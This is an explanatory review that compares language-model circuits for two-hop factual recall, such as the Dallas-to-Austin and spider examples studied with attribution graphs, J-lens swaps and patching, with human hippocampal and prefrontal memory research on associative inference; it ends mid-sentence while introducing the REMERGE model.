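# Comparing language-model circuits with human memory retrieval and planning

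## What would count as the same mechanism in a model and a brain?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside these models, whereas most testing covers only their answers. Neuroscientists have studied for much longer how brains store and combine memories and how they prepare an action or a sentence. Researchers in the two fields now work on questions that look alike: how a system infers a third fact from two it learned separately, and how early it settles on a word that it will produce later. To compare their findings, we need to know what each field's instruments measure and what "the same mechanism" would mean for systems as different as a brain and a computer program.

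### Inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models share a design called the transformer. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Gaperon, the 32-layer model at the centre of *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026)). The vector then passes through the layers one after another, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

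$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The formula omits a rescaling step. Attention moves information between token positions through several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the current position supplies a query and every position it can reach supplies a key. The closer a key is to the query, the more of that position's content the head copies to the current position. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the content of each position separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components, so it can be separated into each component's contribution.

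In these models, attention lets each position draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The final layer converts the stream at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model adds each new token to the text and makes another pass.

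"Early" in a language model can refer to layers or to tokens. Early and late layers are steps within a single prediction, while early and late tokens are positions in the text. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the two. Neither corresponds directly to a moment in a brain.

### Reading and altering a model's activity

Individual neurons in these networks are hard to study because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activity that each tend to represent one concept. Finding a feature shows that the activity contains a pattern matching the concept. It does not show that this is the only way to divide up the activity, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that other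 divisions also fit. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together cause a behaviour. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also recover little of the information where the model does use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in models that counted objects in images. Late in the network, probes could read the count from the positions covering the objects, but swapping the activity at those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability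 is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related gap in a fact-checking task with truthful and deceptive answers. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped that output far more than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

Three methods go beyond reading and change the activity. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. If the behaviour suffers, it depended on that component in some way, but an unchanged answer does not prove the component idle, since later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss. Activation patching copies part of the activity from one run into another and measures the difference:

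$$s = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{\text{patched}}))$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ and $M$ is a score such as the gap between the right answer and a rival. A large $s$ shows that the replaced activity makes a difference to the answer, without identifying the operation that the component performs. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activity to push the output in some direction. When the push works reliably, that direction has causal influence, though the push may act through pathways that the model does not ordinarily use.

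### Three brain areas and the instruments trained on them

The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is critical for forming and using long-term memories of facts and events. *Coordinating Cognition* (Marcoccia, Chiacchierini and Campolongo, 2026) describes the neighbouring entorhinal cortex as the hippocampus's main gateway to the rest of the cortex. The upper layers of the entorhinal cortex send signals into the hippocampus, where they pass through three subregions: the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1. A second route goes straight to CA1. CA1 and its neighbour, the subiculum, send the result back to the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex, which pass it on to the wider cortex. Researchers credit the longer route with pattern completion, the recovery of a full memory from a partial cue. Signals can go round this loop repeatedly while a person thinks. A language model's forward pass has no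 such loop. Information goes through the layers once, and the model gets another pass only by writing a token.

The roles of the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, overlap. The prefrontal cortex is traditionally associated with decisions and with holding information in mind, but Rubin, Schwarb and colleagues (2017) argue in *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* that it is also a necessary part of the memory system, and that the hippocampus contributes to decision-making. According to evidence in *Integration of overlapping sequences emerges with consolidation*, damage to the medial (inner) part of the prefrontal cortex impairs associative inference, the ability to connect A with C after learning A with B and B with C separately.

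An experiment on mice connects all three areas. In *The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus*, de Sousa, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) let mice explore one enclosure and, seven days later, a different one, where the mice afterwards received a shock. Mice normally keep two such memories apart. When the researchers inhibited the lower medial prefrontal cortex during the second visit, the mice later froze in fear in the first enclosure too, where they had never been shocked. They froze much less in a new, third enclosure, so general fearfulness does not explain the result. The two memories also shared more neurons in CA1. The prefrontal cortex kept the memories apart through its connections to the entorhinal cortex. Inhibiting the prefrontal cortex made no difference when the visits were only five hours apart, because mice link the two memories at that interval anyway.

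Nobody can do this in people, and the methods available for humans all have limits. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. It is also slow. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared language models with fMRI recordings that have one sample every two seconds. fMRI can show which regions carry information about something, but not the order of steps in a quick thought. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects, from outside the head, the faint magnetic fields of many neurons active together. It follows changes by the millisecond but locates them poorly, especially in deep structures like the hippocampus.

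Single-neuron recording in humans depends on patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, usually epilepsy. Researchers have found cells that respond to one particular concept across quite different pictures, and cells that become active again shortly before a person reports a memory. Recording these cells is the closest human counterpart to looking at a feature in a language model, but the sample is small and limited to places that suit the patient's treatment. Salehjahromi and colleagues note that a cell active before a memory report might be retrieving the memory, signalling confidence in it or preparing the spoken answer, and that the recording alone is not enough to tell which.

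Lesions, or damaged areas, provide causal evidence. They show whether a person can still do something without the area, but other areas may have adapted in the meantime, and the damage rarely follows anatomical borders. Hu and colleagues describe an example in songbirds. Briefly silencing a certain song area in a zebra finch also disrupts the circuits downstream, and the bird's singing breaks down at once. If researchers destroy the area instead, the singing suffers but then recovers.

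A series of interventions can reveal more about a mechanism than a single one. Hu and colleagues describe work on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in both halves of the frontal motor cortex predicted what the animal would do. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to its course. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Each half could hold the plan and restore it to the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

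### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels, which provide a vocabulary for comparing systems as different as a language model and a brain. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps that solve it, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models and repeats one of Marr's examples, the cash register. A cash register's task is addition, so the total must not depend on the order in which items are entered. One register might add in decimal and another in binary, which are different algorithms, and either algorithm could run on gears or chips.

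The difference between neurons and computer chips does not by itself rule out a shared algorithm. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that, even within a single network, an algorithm can persist during training while the components that carry it out change.

Matching outputs do not establish a shared mechanism. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve and a pupil who can multiply will give the same answers within the table, but only the second can work out 13 times 14. Barez and colleagues note that two models can likewise behave identically but compute in radically different ways, one by a robust method and the other by brittle shortcuts.

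What, then, does it take for a physical system to run a given algorithm? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer in terms of interventions. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the low-level system and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate states of the system into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translate interventions in the same way. The system implements the algorithm if, for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers,

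$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

This means that altering the hardware and translating the result gives the same outcome as making the matching change in the algorithm and running it. The worked example is an algorithm that takes four binary digits, checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the checks agree. A network of 13 units implements it. The network represents whether the first two digits match through whether two particular units have equal activity, and no single unit represents it. Four other units correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Yet copying the pair's activity from a run on different digits changes the output exactly as overwriting the result of the check in the algorithm would.

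The translation has to be fairly simple, or the definition will count too many things as the same mechanism. Barez and colleagues report that, with a complicated enough translation, researchers can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm they choose.

### Four tests, and one question about Dallas

A claimed resemblance between a model and a brain can face four tests, each harder to pass than the one before.

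1. Behaviour: both give the same answers to the same questions.
2. Decoding: researchers can read the same intermediate information from the activity of both.
3. Intervention: changing that information changes the answer in the same way in both.
4. Order and failure: the steps come in the same sequence, and both go wrong on the same kinds of case.

The prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" poses a two-hop question, one whose answer requires combining two facts. The unstated item that links the facts, here Texas, is called the bridge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this prompt to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku takes both steps or relies on a memorised shortcut. Suppose that researchers give the same question to a model and a person, and compare the two.

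Suppose a person and a model are both asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and both answer "Austin". They match in behaviour and at Marr's computational level, which describes the task, but the shared answer doesn't show that they match at the lower levels. The person may have first identified the state as Texas, while the model relied on similar sentences in its training text. The reverse is also possible, since people memorise things too.

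Researchers using decoding would look for a representation of Texas. A probe might read it from the model's residual stream in the middle layers, and a classifier might detect a Texas-like pattern in the person's brain activity between question and answer. This would be better evidence, but still weak, because "Dallas" evokes Texas even when the question doesn't require it. A sensible control is to ask which football team plays in Dallas. If Texas is just as easy to decode then, its presence in the original case may be a by-product of reading "Dallas".

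The intervention test checks how the internal activity representing Texas affects the answer. Researchers leave "Dallas" in the question but replace that activity with the activity representing California. A system that looks up the capital of whichever state is represented should now answer "Sacramento", while one that goes straight from Dallas to Austin should still answer "Austin". In a stricter version, researchers ask for the state's largest city and make the same replacement, which should change the answer to "Los Angeles". Success would mean that the replaced activity represents a state in a form that more than one kind of later step can use, rather than just triggering the word "Sacramento".

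This test can't yet be run on humans. Salehjahromi and colleagues report that researchers have selectively manipulated an identified memory state in rodents and in language models, but not in humans or macaques. No one can swap Texas for California in a person's head, and mice, in which something comparable might be attempted, can't do a task about state capitals. Any comparison with people has to rely on lesions and stimulation of whole circuits, or on causal evidence from animals doing simpler tasks. A match between a model and a human at this level is therefore nearly always inferred from several partial sources.

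For the last test, Texas should be represented before Austin in both systems, in a lower layer of the model and a fraction of a second earlier in the person. Only the order can be compared, since a layer has no fixed equivalent in milliseconds. fMRI would probably be too slow to detect that order in the brain.

Errors can help us compare the mechanisms of a model and a brain without looking inside either. Suppose someone who believes Dallas is in Oklahoma is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If they work out the state first and then its capital, they will answer "Oklahoma City". A system that had memorised whole answers would instead do well on famous cities and badly on obscure ones, even when it could give each of the two facts separately. Psychologists have long used errors and reaction times to infer algorithms they could not observe. Ku and colleagues describe a test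 in which GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. A person counting one letter at a time has no reason to succeed at 30 and fail at 29. But the number 30 is much more common in written text, and a test that used only lists of 30 letters would have made the model appear to count about as well as people do.

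## How does a language model answer a two-hop question without writing out the steps?

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing out any steps. To find out whether the model uses Texas to reach this answer, Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the model that is easier to interpret. They trained 30 million features to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, kept the real model's attention patterns on the prompt, and added correction terms for whatever the features missed. They then traced which features influenced which others, removed the weak links, and sorted the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings.

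The resulting attribution graph has two branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that push the model towards outputting the name of some capital. The branches meet in features that make the model output "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so both the two-step route and a shortcut operate on this prompt.

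Because the graph describes the stand-in, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by inhibiting one group of features at a time (setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values). When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. So the model represents which state is in question separately from what the question asks about it. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports a similar separation even in questions about a single fact, where information about the relation (such as "capital of") begins to control the answer at the last token in the middle layers, but information about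 the particular country does so only in late layers.

For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". Other replacements also worked, but places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

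Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore passes the intervention test on this question. The swap doesn't measure how much the Texas route normally contributes to the answer, because a strong enough California signal could overpower the direct link between Dallas and "Austin" however strong that link usually is. The Dallas question is also a hand-picked success. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. We need experiments on many questions to know how common such bridges are.

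### Earlier searches for the bridge

Such experiments had begun a year earlier with less precise methods. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues gave three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge here is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they changed the song to "Thriller", which is by a different singer, and checked whether Stevie Wonder was more prominent inside the model with the original wording. They measured prominence with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer directly into word scores, skipping the remaining layers. At the best layer, the original wording made the name more prominent in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

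To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the residual stream in the direction that most increased the prominence of Stevie Wonder. If the model uses the bridge, its predictions should move closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions did so in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so the bigger model was no better at this step. Both tests succeeded in the same case about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the rate varied widely between kinds of fact. The design may account for some of this weakness, because the researchers changed one layer at a time and measured only the direction in which a tiny nudge moved the predictions. They could therefore have missed a second hop that draws on several layers.

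Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for where in the model each hop happens. They used six open models and questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge, or intermediate answer, is John Lennon. A model can sometimes answer such a question from a direct association between the starting entity and the final answer, a problem that *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) examines at length. Biran and colleagues therefore dropped every question that a model still answered correctly after they deleted the part equivalent to either "Imagine" or "the performer of".

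Their main tool was Patchscopes, which copies a vector from the model's activity into a placeholder in another prompt, designed to make the model describe whatever is in that position. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector contained him in a form the model can use. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge first appeared at the word "Imagine" around layer 8, on average, and the answer first appeared at the last word of the prompt around layer 17. Information passed between these two positions mostly in the middle layers.

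Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They suspected that the model identifies the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they invented back-patching, which records the vector at a later layer, then runs the prompt again with that vector inserted at an earlier layer. This gives the model more layers in which to finish. Back-patching produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers in 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

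This result is less impressive than it looks, because a 32-layer model offers 496 such pairs and a single success among them was enough to count. The timing evidence is also mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones, at about layer 12 rather than layer 9, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions. Late layers may also still have the facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes recall that needs only some of the layers, often with gaps between them, and that can follow different routes to the same fact. A bridge that appears too late for one set of layers might therefore still be able to use another. Running out of layers probably explains some failures, but Biran and colleagues have not shown that it is the usual cause.

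### The Jacobian lens and the spider

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where the model does not yet encode words in the form that its final layer reads. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction for this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. (The workspace claim in the title is a separate matter.) A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: it gives the amount by which each number in an output changes when someone slightly changes each number in an input. Here the input is the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and the output is the stream at the final layer, $L$, at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The J-lens averages these tables over all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts:

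$$J_\ell = \underset{t \le t'}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read a particular state $h_\ell$, the lens multiplies it by this average and then applies the model's own last step, a rescaling followed by the matrix $W_U$ that turns the stream into word scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranking of the words that this state makes the model more likely to say, on average, now or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, gives the logit lens. A state may lead to a word in one prompt for accidental reasons, so the J-lens averages over many prompts to find the words the state tends to produce.

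Each word in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is a direction in the residual stream. The J-space is the set of states that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

The vectors make it possible to exchange one concept for another without touching much else. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the vectors for the old and the new word, and let $V$ be the matrix with these two as its columns. The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the amounts of the two words in the current state, $c = V^\dagger h$. The edit exchanges those amounts, an operation written $\sigma$, and puts them back:

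$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers detected it in the middle layers with the J-lens. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, swapping the bridge (the unstated intermediate step, such as "spider") for a random one of the same type. The top answer matched the new bridge in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

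Gurnee and colleagues swapped the bridge (such as "spider" for "ant") and, separately, the answer ("8" for "6"), then compared the layers at which each swap worked. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth at the median. If it worked only because the vector for "spider" contains a bit of "8" and the vector for "ant" a bit of "6", it would change the answer directly, and both swaps should work at the same depth. This result is some of the best evidence that the model uses the bridge before it has the answer, because it compares the effects of two interventions and does not depend on when a word becomes readable.

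The researchers also tested whether the J-lens captures the part of the bridge's representation that affects the answer. For each of 90 questions, they built a representation of the bridge without using the lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that hinted at the same bridge in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all bridges. They split the result into the part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for that of another bridge changed the answer to match the new bridge in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. Even that 28% came mostly through the J-space, since it fell to 6% when the researchers held the bridge's J-space values at their original level so that later layers could not rewrite them.

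Averaging over different questions about the same bridge should have cancelled out most of what was specific to any one answer. The successful swaps therefore also suggest that the model represents the bridge in a form that several kinds of second step can use. This result comes close to passing the stricter version of the Texas test.

The sequence can have more than two steps, at least in arithmetic. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 reached it about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached it only near the end. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered causally.

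### A small open model stops halfway

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's internals, so they must use open models to replicate the findings. In one of the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he independently replicated some of them on an open model. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, with 46 American cities and 51 cities elsewhere.

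The model got only 25 of the American questions and 30 of the others right. Most of its wrong answers named the region containing the city instead of the capital. Asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa, it answered "Florida", and for Zurich it answered "Switzerland". A system that went straight from city to capital would be unlikely to make this mistake, so these errors fit a two-step process that sometimes ends after the first step. But the prompt ends with "the state containing Tampa is", so a model that gave too little weight to the opening words would also answer "Florida".

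On the questions the model answered correctly, the edits worked better than they had on Claude. At the position of the city's name, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state with a new one at four times the strength of the original. The answer changed to the new state's capital in 92% of 40 American pairs, and the equivalent swap of countries worked in 98% of pairs. Random changes of the same size never worked. Swapping the city, Dallas for Oakland, worked less often than swapping the state, in 65% and 85% of pairs respectively. If the model had relied mainly on a memorised link from city to capital, changing the city should have had the larger effect.

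Texas is readable in two places: at "Dallas", from about layer 6, and at the last word of the prompt, from layer 23. Austin becomes readable at the last word three layers later, but this sequence is not the calculation that produces the answer. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped Texas for California at the last word, the model said "California", not "Sacramento". Across all the American pairs, swaps at this position produced the new capital at most 8% of the time. By the time of the swap, the last word had apparently already received the capital, or something that determined it, from the position of "Dallas".

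The questions about other countries show the opposite mismatch. In 77% of them, the capital became readable at the last word no later than the country did. Zahedi and colleagues note that a memorised shortcut would look like this. Yet swapping the country worked on 98% of these questions, so the model was using the country at the city's position. For these questions, at least, the order in which words became readable was a poor guide to the order in which the model used them.

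Similar caution applies to failed J-lens swaps. On separate antonym and French-translation tasks, swaps with J-lens vectors succeeded at most 7% of the time, although copying the whole state at that position from another prompt worked in 80–88% of cases. The state contained the information, but the lens missed it, perhaps because words with many meanings have no consistent average effect. In some of the 30% of swaps that failed on Sonnet and Opus, the model may likewise have had a bridge that the lens missed.

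### Many candidates, and answers that appear early

In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) argue that the model usually holds several bridge items at once rather than one. Their example question is what letter the name of a banana's colour begins with. In the middle layers of Llama-2-13B, "yellow", "brown" and "green" all became active. In the last layers, the letters y, b and g became active to corresponding degrees.

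They tested the idea on 6,547 questions about the birthplaces of celebrities, such as the currency or the calling code of the country concerned. For each type of question, they listed the strengths of 117 candidate countries in a middle layer as a vector $\vec{A}_1$ and the strengths of the possible answers in the last layer as $\vec{A}_2$. They then looked for one fixed matrix $Q_2$, the same for every celebrity, such that

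$$\vec{A}_2 \approx Q_2\,\vec{A}_1$$

From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, this simple rule explained more than half of the variance in the final answers, averaged over question types and four open models. It still explained more than 30% when the researchers asked about invented people. A model cannot have memorised the currency of an invented person's birthplace, so a direct link from person to answer does not explain the pattern.

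Shalev and colleagues did not change any activity, and they say that their results do not show causation. The results are consistent with two steps, since the countries rise first and fade as the answers rise. But they suggest that the first step may pass on a weighted set of candidates, with the model working out the second hop for all of them together. A successful swap is compatible with this, because exchanging the strongest candidate would shift the final ranking whether the model passes on one candidate or several.

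Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, offer a more direct challenge. They used Patchscopes on questions with two, three or four hops and noted the first layer at which each item in the chain became readable. Sometimes the final answer, read at the last word, appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge, read at the subject (the item the question starts from). Information can only move up through the layers, so the model could hardly have derived that early trace of the answer from the bridge. In Llama 3 8B, among questions where both items were readable, this inversion occurred in 37% of those with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four.

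On average, Llama 3's first bridge appeared around layer 5 on two-hop questions and the answer around layer 10, which is the expected order. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared first, around layer 4, and the first bridge around layer 6. In GPT-J, an older model, the first bridge appeared before the answer on average, even on four-hop questions.

Liu and colleagues attribute the inversions to recall followed by extraction. Early layers loosely recall many facts suggested by the wording, possibly including the answer, and attention in later layers picks out what fits. They compare the early trace of the answer to an intuition. To test whether this trace influences the output, they replaced the activity at single positions with corrupted activity and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last few words lowered that probability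 more than corrupting the subject did, but in the stronger Llama 3, the subject mattered much more. The loose early recall may therefore matter most in models that are bad at these questions.

This account also suggests a second explanation for why back-patching works. Inserting a late vector into an early layer might help because it gives the model more layers for the second hop, as Biran and colleagues believe, or because it strengthens a tentative answer formed early on. We can't distinguish these explanations from the rescue rates alone.

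The evidence for the inversions comes entirely from Patchscopes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its output from early layers is noisy and often mentions common items such as countries and cities, which may match the right answer by luck. After they filtered out the least relevant output, the answer kept its lead in Llama 3 on four-hop questions, but one filter cut that lead to a fraction of a layer. The Gemma experiments also showed that a model might not use a word that researchers can read in its activity.

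### How far "two steps in order" holds

Causal evidence supports the modest claim that, when a model answers a two-hop question correctly, activity representing the bridge helps to determine the answer. Swaps have shown this in four Claude models and in Gemma, with two different ways of finding the bridge. There is less evidence that the bridge comes before the answer. The main evidence is the difference in depth between the two kinds of swap in Sonnet 4.5, supported by readings from several open models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an especially clear case, in which the fifth layer alone marked the transition from the first hop to the second in the model under study.

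The evidence suggests that the two steps overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a direct route to the answer ran alongside the one through the bridge. Several candidate bridges may be active together, and early traces of the answer may already be present while the bridge is still forming. "In order" therefore describes only the main line of influence.

Researchers have not settled whether models recall longer chains of facts step by step. The arithmetic example ran in sequence through three steps, but a model has little chance of guessing a sum from its first number. It may be able to guess more often with facts about the same person or country, which tend to occur together in text. Liu and colleagues corrupted whole positions in their longer questions and did not swap individual bridges. One test would be to replace the second bridge in a four-hop question. If the answer changed to match, the model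 would be using that bridge, no matter how early the original answer had become readable. If the answer stayed the same although the edit had clearly changed the bridge, the case for step-by-step recall would be much weaker for long chains than for the Dallas question.

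## How do people link two separate memories to reach a third fact?

Psychologists who study how people combine memories usually teach them new, arbitrary pairs of items in the laboratory. A person may have memorised the answer to the Dallas question, but with arbitrary pairs, researchers can make sure that nobody has seen the final answer before. However, these experiments test fresh memories, and people may combine facts they have known for decades in a different way.

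### A violin, a kettle and a hat

Suppose a person sees a picture of a violin beside a kettle and later sees the same kettle beside a hat. The person is then shown the violin and asked whether it goes with the hat or with a candle. The candle is just as familiar but comes from another set (a lamp with a boot, then the boot with the candle). The right answer is the hat, because the violin and the hat were both paired with the kettle, although they never appeared together. This is called associative inference, and the violin is A, the kettle is B, or the bridge, and the hat is C. *The effects of episodic context on memory integration* (Liu, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example in which you meet a colleague with her daughter in the park, remember seeing the girl there with a man the week before, and infer that the man and your colleague are somehow related.

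People are good at linking two memories when they know the pairs well. In the first experiment of *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* (Banino, Koster and colleagues, 2016), participants chose correctly on about 93% of AB questions, 89% of BC questions and 83% of AC questions, which required linking the two pairs. They took about 2.8 seconds on AB questions, 3.6 on BC and 4.7 on AC.

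A rough calculation shows how much of the drop on AC comes from forgetting the pairs. Assume that people who know both pairs always infer correctly, that everyone else guesses between the two options, and that knowing one pair is independent of knowing the other. If $p$ is the accuracy on each kind of question, then

$$p_{AC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p_{AB}-1)(2p_{BC}-1)$$

For the first experiment this gives 84%, almost exactly what Banino and colleagues observed. In their second experiment, participants didn't expect AC questions and were told to keep the pairs separate in memory. Their scores of 89% on AB and 80% on BC predict 73% on AC, but they scored only 66%. So people who have no reason to connect two pairs sometimes fail to do so even when they remember both.

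Binte Mohd Ikhsan, Bisby and colleagues (2020), in *EPS mid-career prize 2018*, had participants learn chains of three pairs, AB, BC and CD, made up of people, places, objects and animals. Accuracy on AC rose and fell with the product of accuracy on AB and BC, which directly supports the multiplication rule. It did not vary with accuracy on CD, which belongs to the same chain but does not link A to C, so inference depends on the particular pairs that form the path.

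### Merged when learned, or combined at recall

The two main accounts differ on when people make the connection. In the first, they make it while learning. When the kettle appears with the hat, it reminds the person of the violin, and the brain stores all three together. The person can later answer a question about the violin with only one act of recall. In the second account, the brain stores the two pairs separately, and the person combines them only when they need to answer a question that involves both.

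Both accounts rely on pattern completion, in which part of a memory brings back the rest, but they differ on when the completion needed to link the memories happens. If memories merge, the kettle has to bring back the violin during learning, whereas if people combine them at recall, the violin has to bring back the kettle during the test. Evidence that the human hippocampus performs pattern completion therefore doesn't support one account over the other. For example, *Holistic Recollection via Pattern Completion Involves Hippocampal Subfield CA3* linked activity in CA3 to the return of parts of an event that participants hadn't been asked about.

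The best-known evidence for merging comes from an fMRI experiment that Dagmar Zeithamova and Alison Preston published in 2010, described in *Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories* (Kumaran and McClelland, 2012). Twenty-three people saw each of 144 overlapping pairs of objects once. They later scored 82% on the pairs and 64% on AC, with individual AC scores between 47% and 90%. The hippocampus was more active while people studied a BC pair if they later answered the matching AC question correctly. Its activity during AB pairs showed no such difference. Zeithamova and Preston took this as a sign of merging, since the BC pair offers the first chance to connect all three objects.

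Kumaran and McClelland showed that the same results could arise without merged memories. Their computer model stores every pair separately, and they simulated better and worse learners by making the stored connections slightly stronger or weaker (1.52 against 1.47). The stronger version was better at inference and more active during BC pairs, because those pairs reactivated its memory of AB more strongly. Being reminded of the violin while studying the kettle and the hat may therefore be a sign of a good memory for the violin and the kettle, whether or not the brain later stores all three together.

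After each choice, Banino and colleagues asked people whether the two items had appeared together or were only indirectly linked. If people had merged all three objects into one memory, they should find this hard to tell, and those who are good at inference should be worse at it. Instead, the better people remembered which items had appeared together, the better they inferred. This favours combination at recall, though some sets of objects may simply be more memorable, which would improve both scores. People also remembered poorly whether B and C had appeared together (57%, where guessing gives 50%), so the overlap did make some memories less distinct.

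### An output that becomes the next cue

Kumaran and McClelland call their model REMERGE. It has one layer of units for single items and another for stored pairs, with connections running in both directions. Each pair has its own unit, an idealised version of the way the hippocampus is thought to keep similar experiences apart. The pair units compete, and the activity of unit $i$ is

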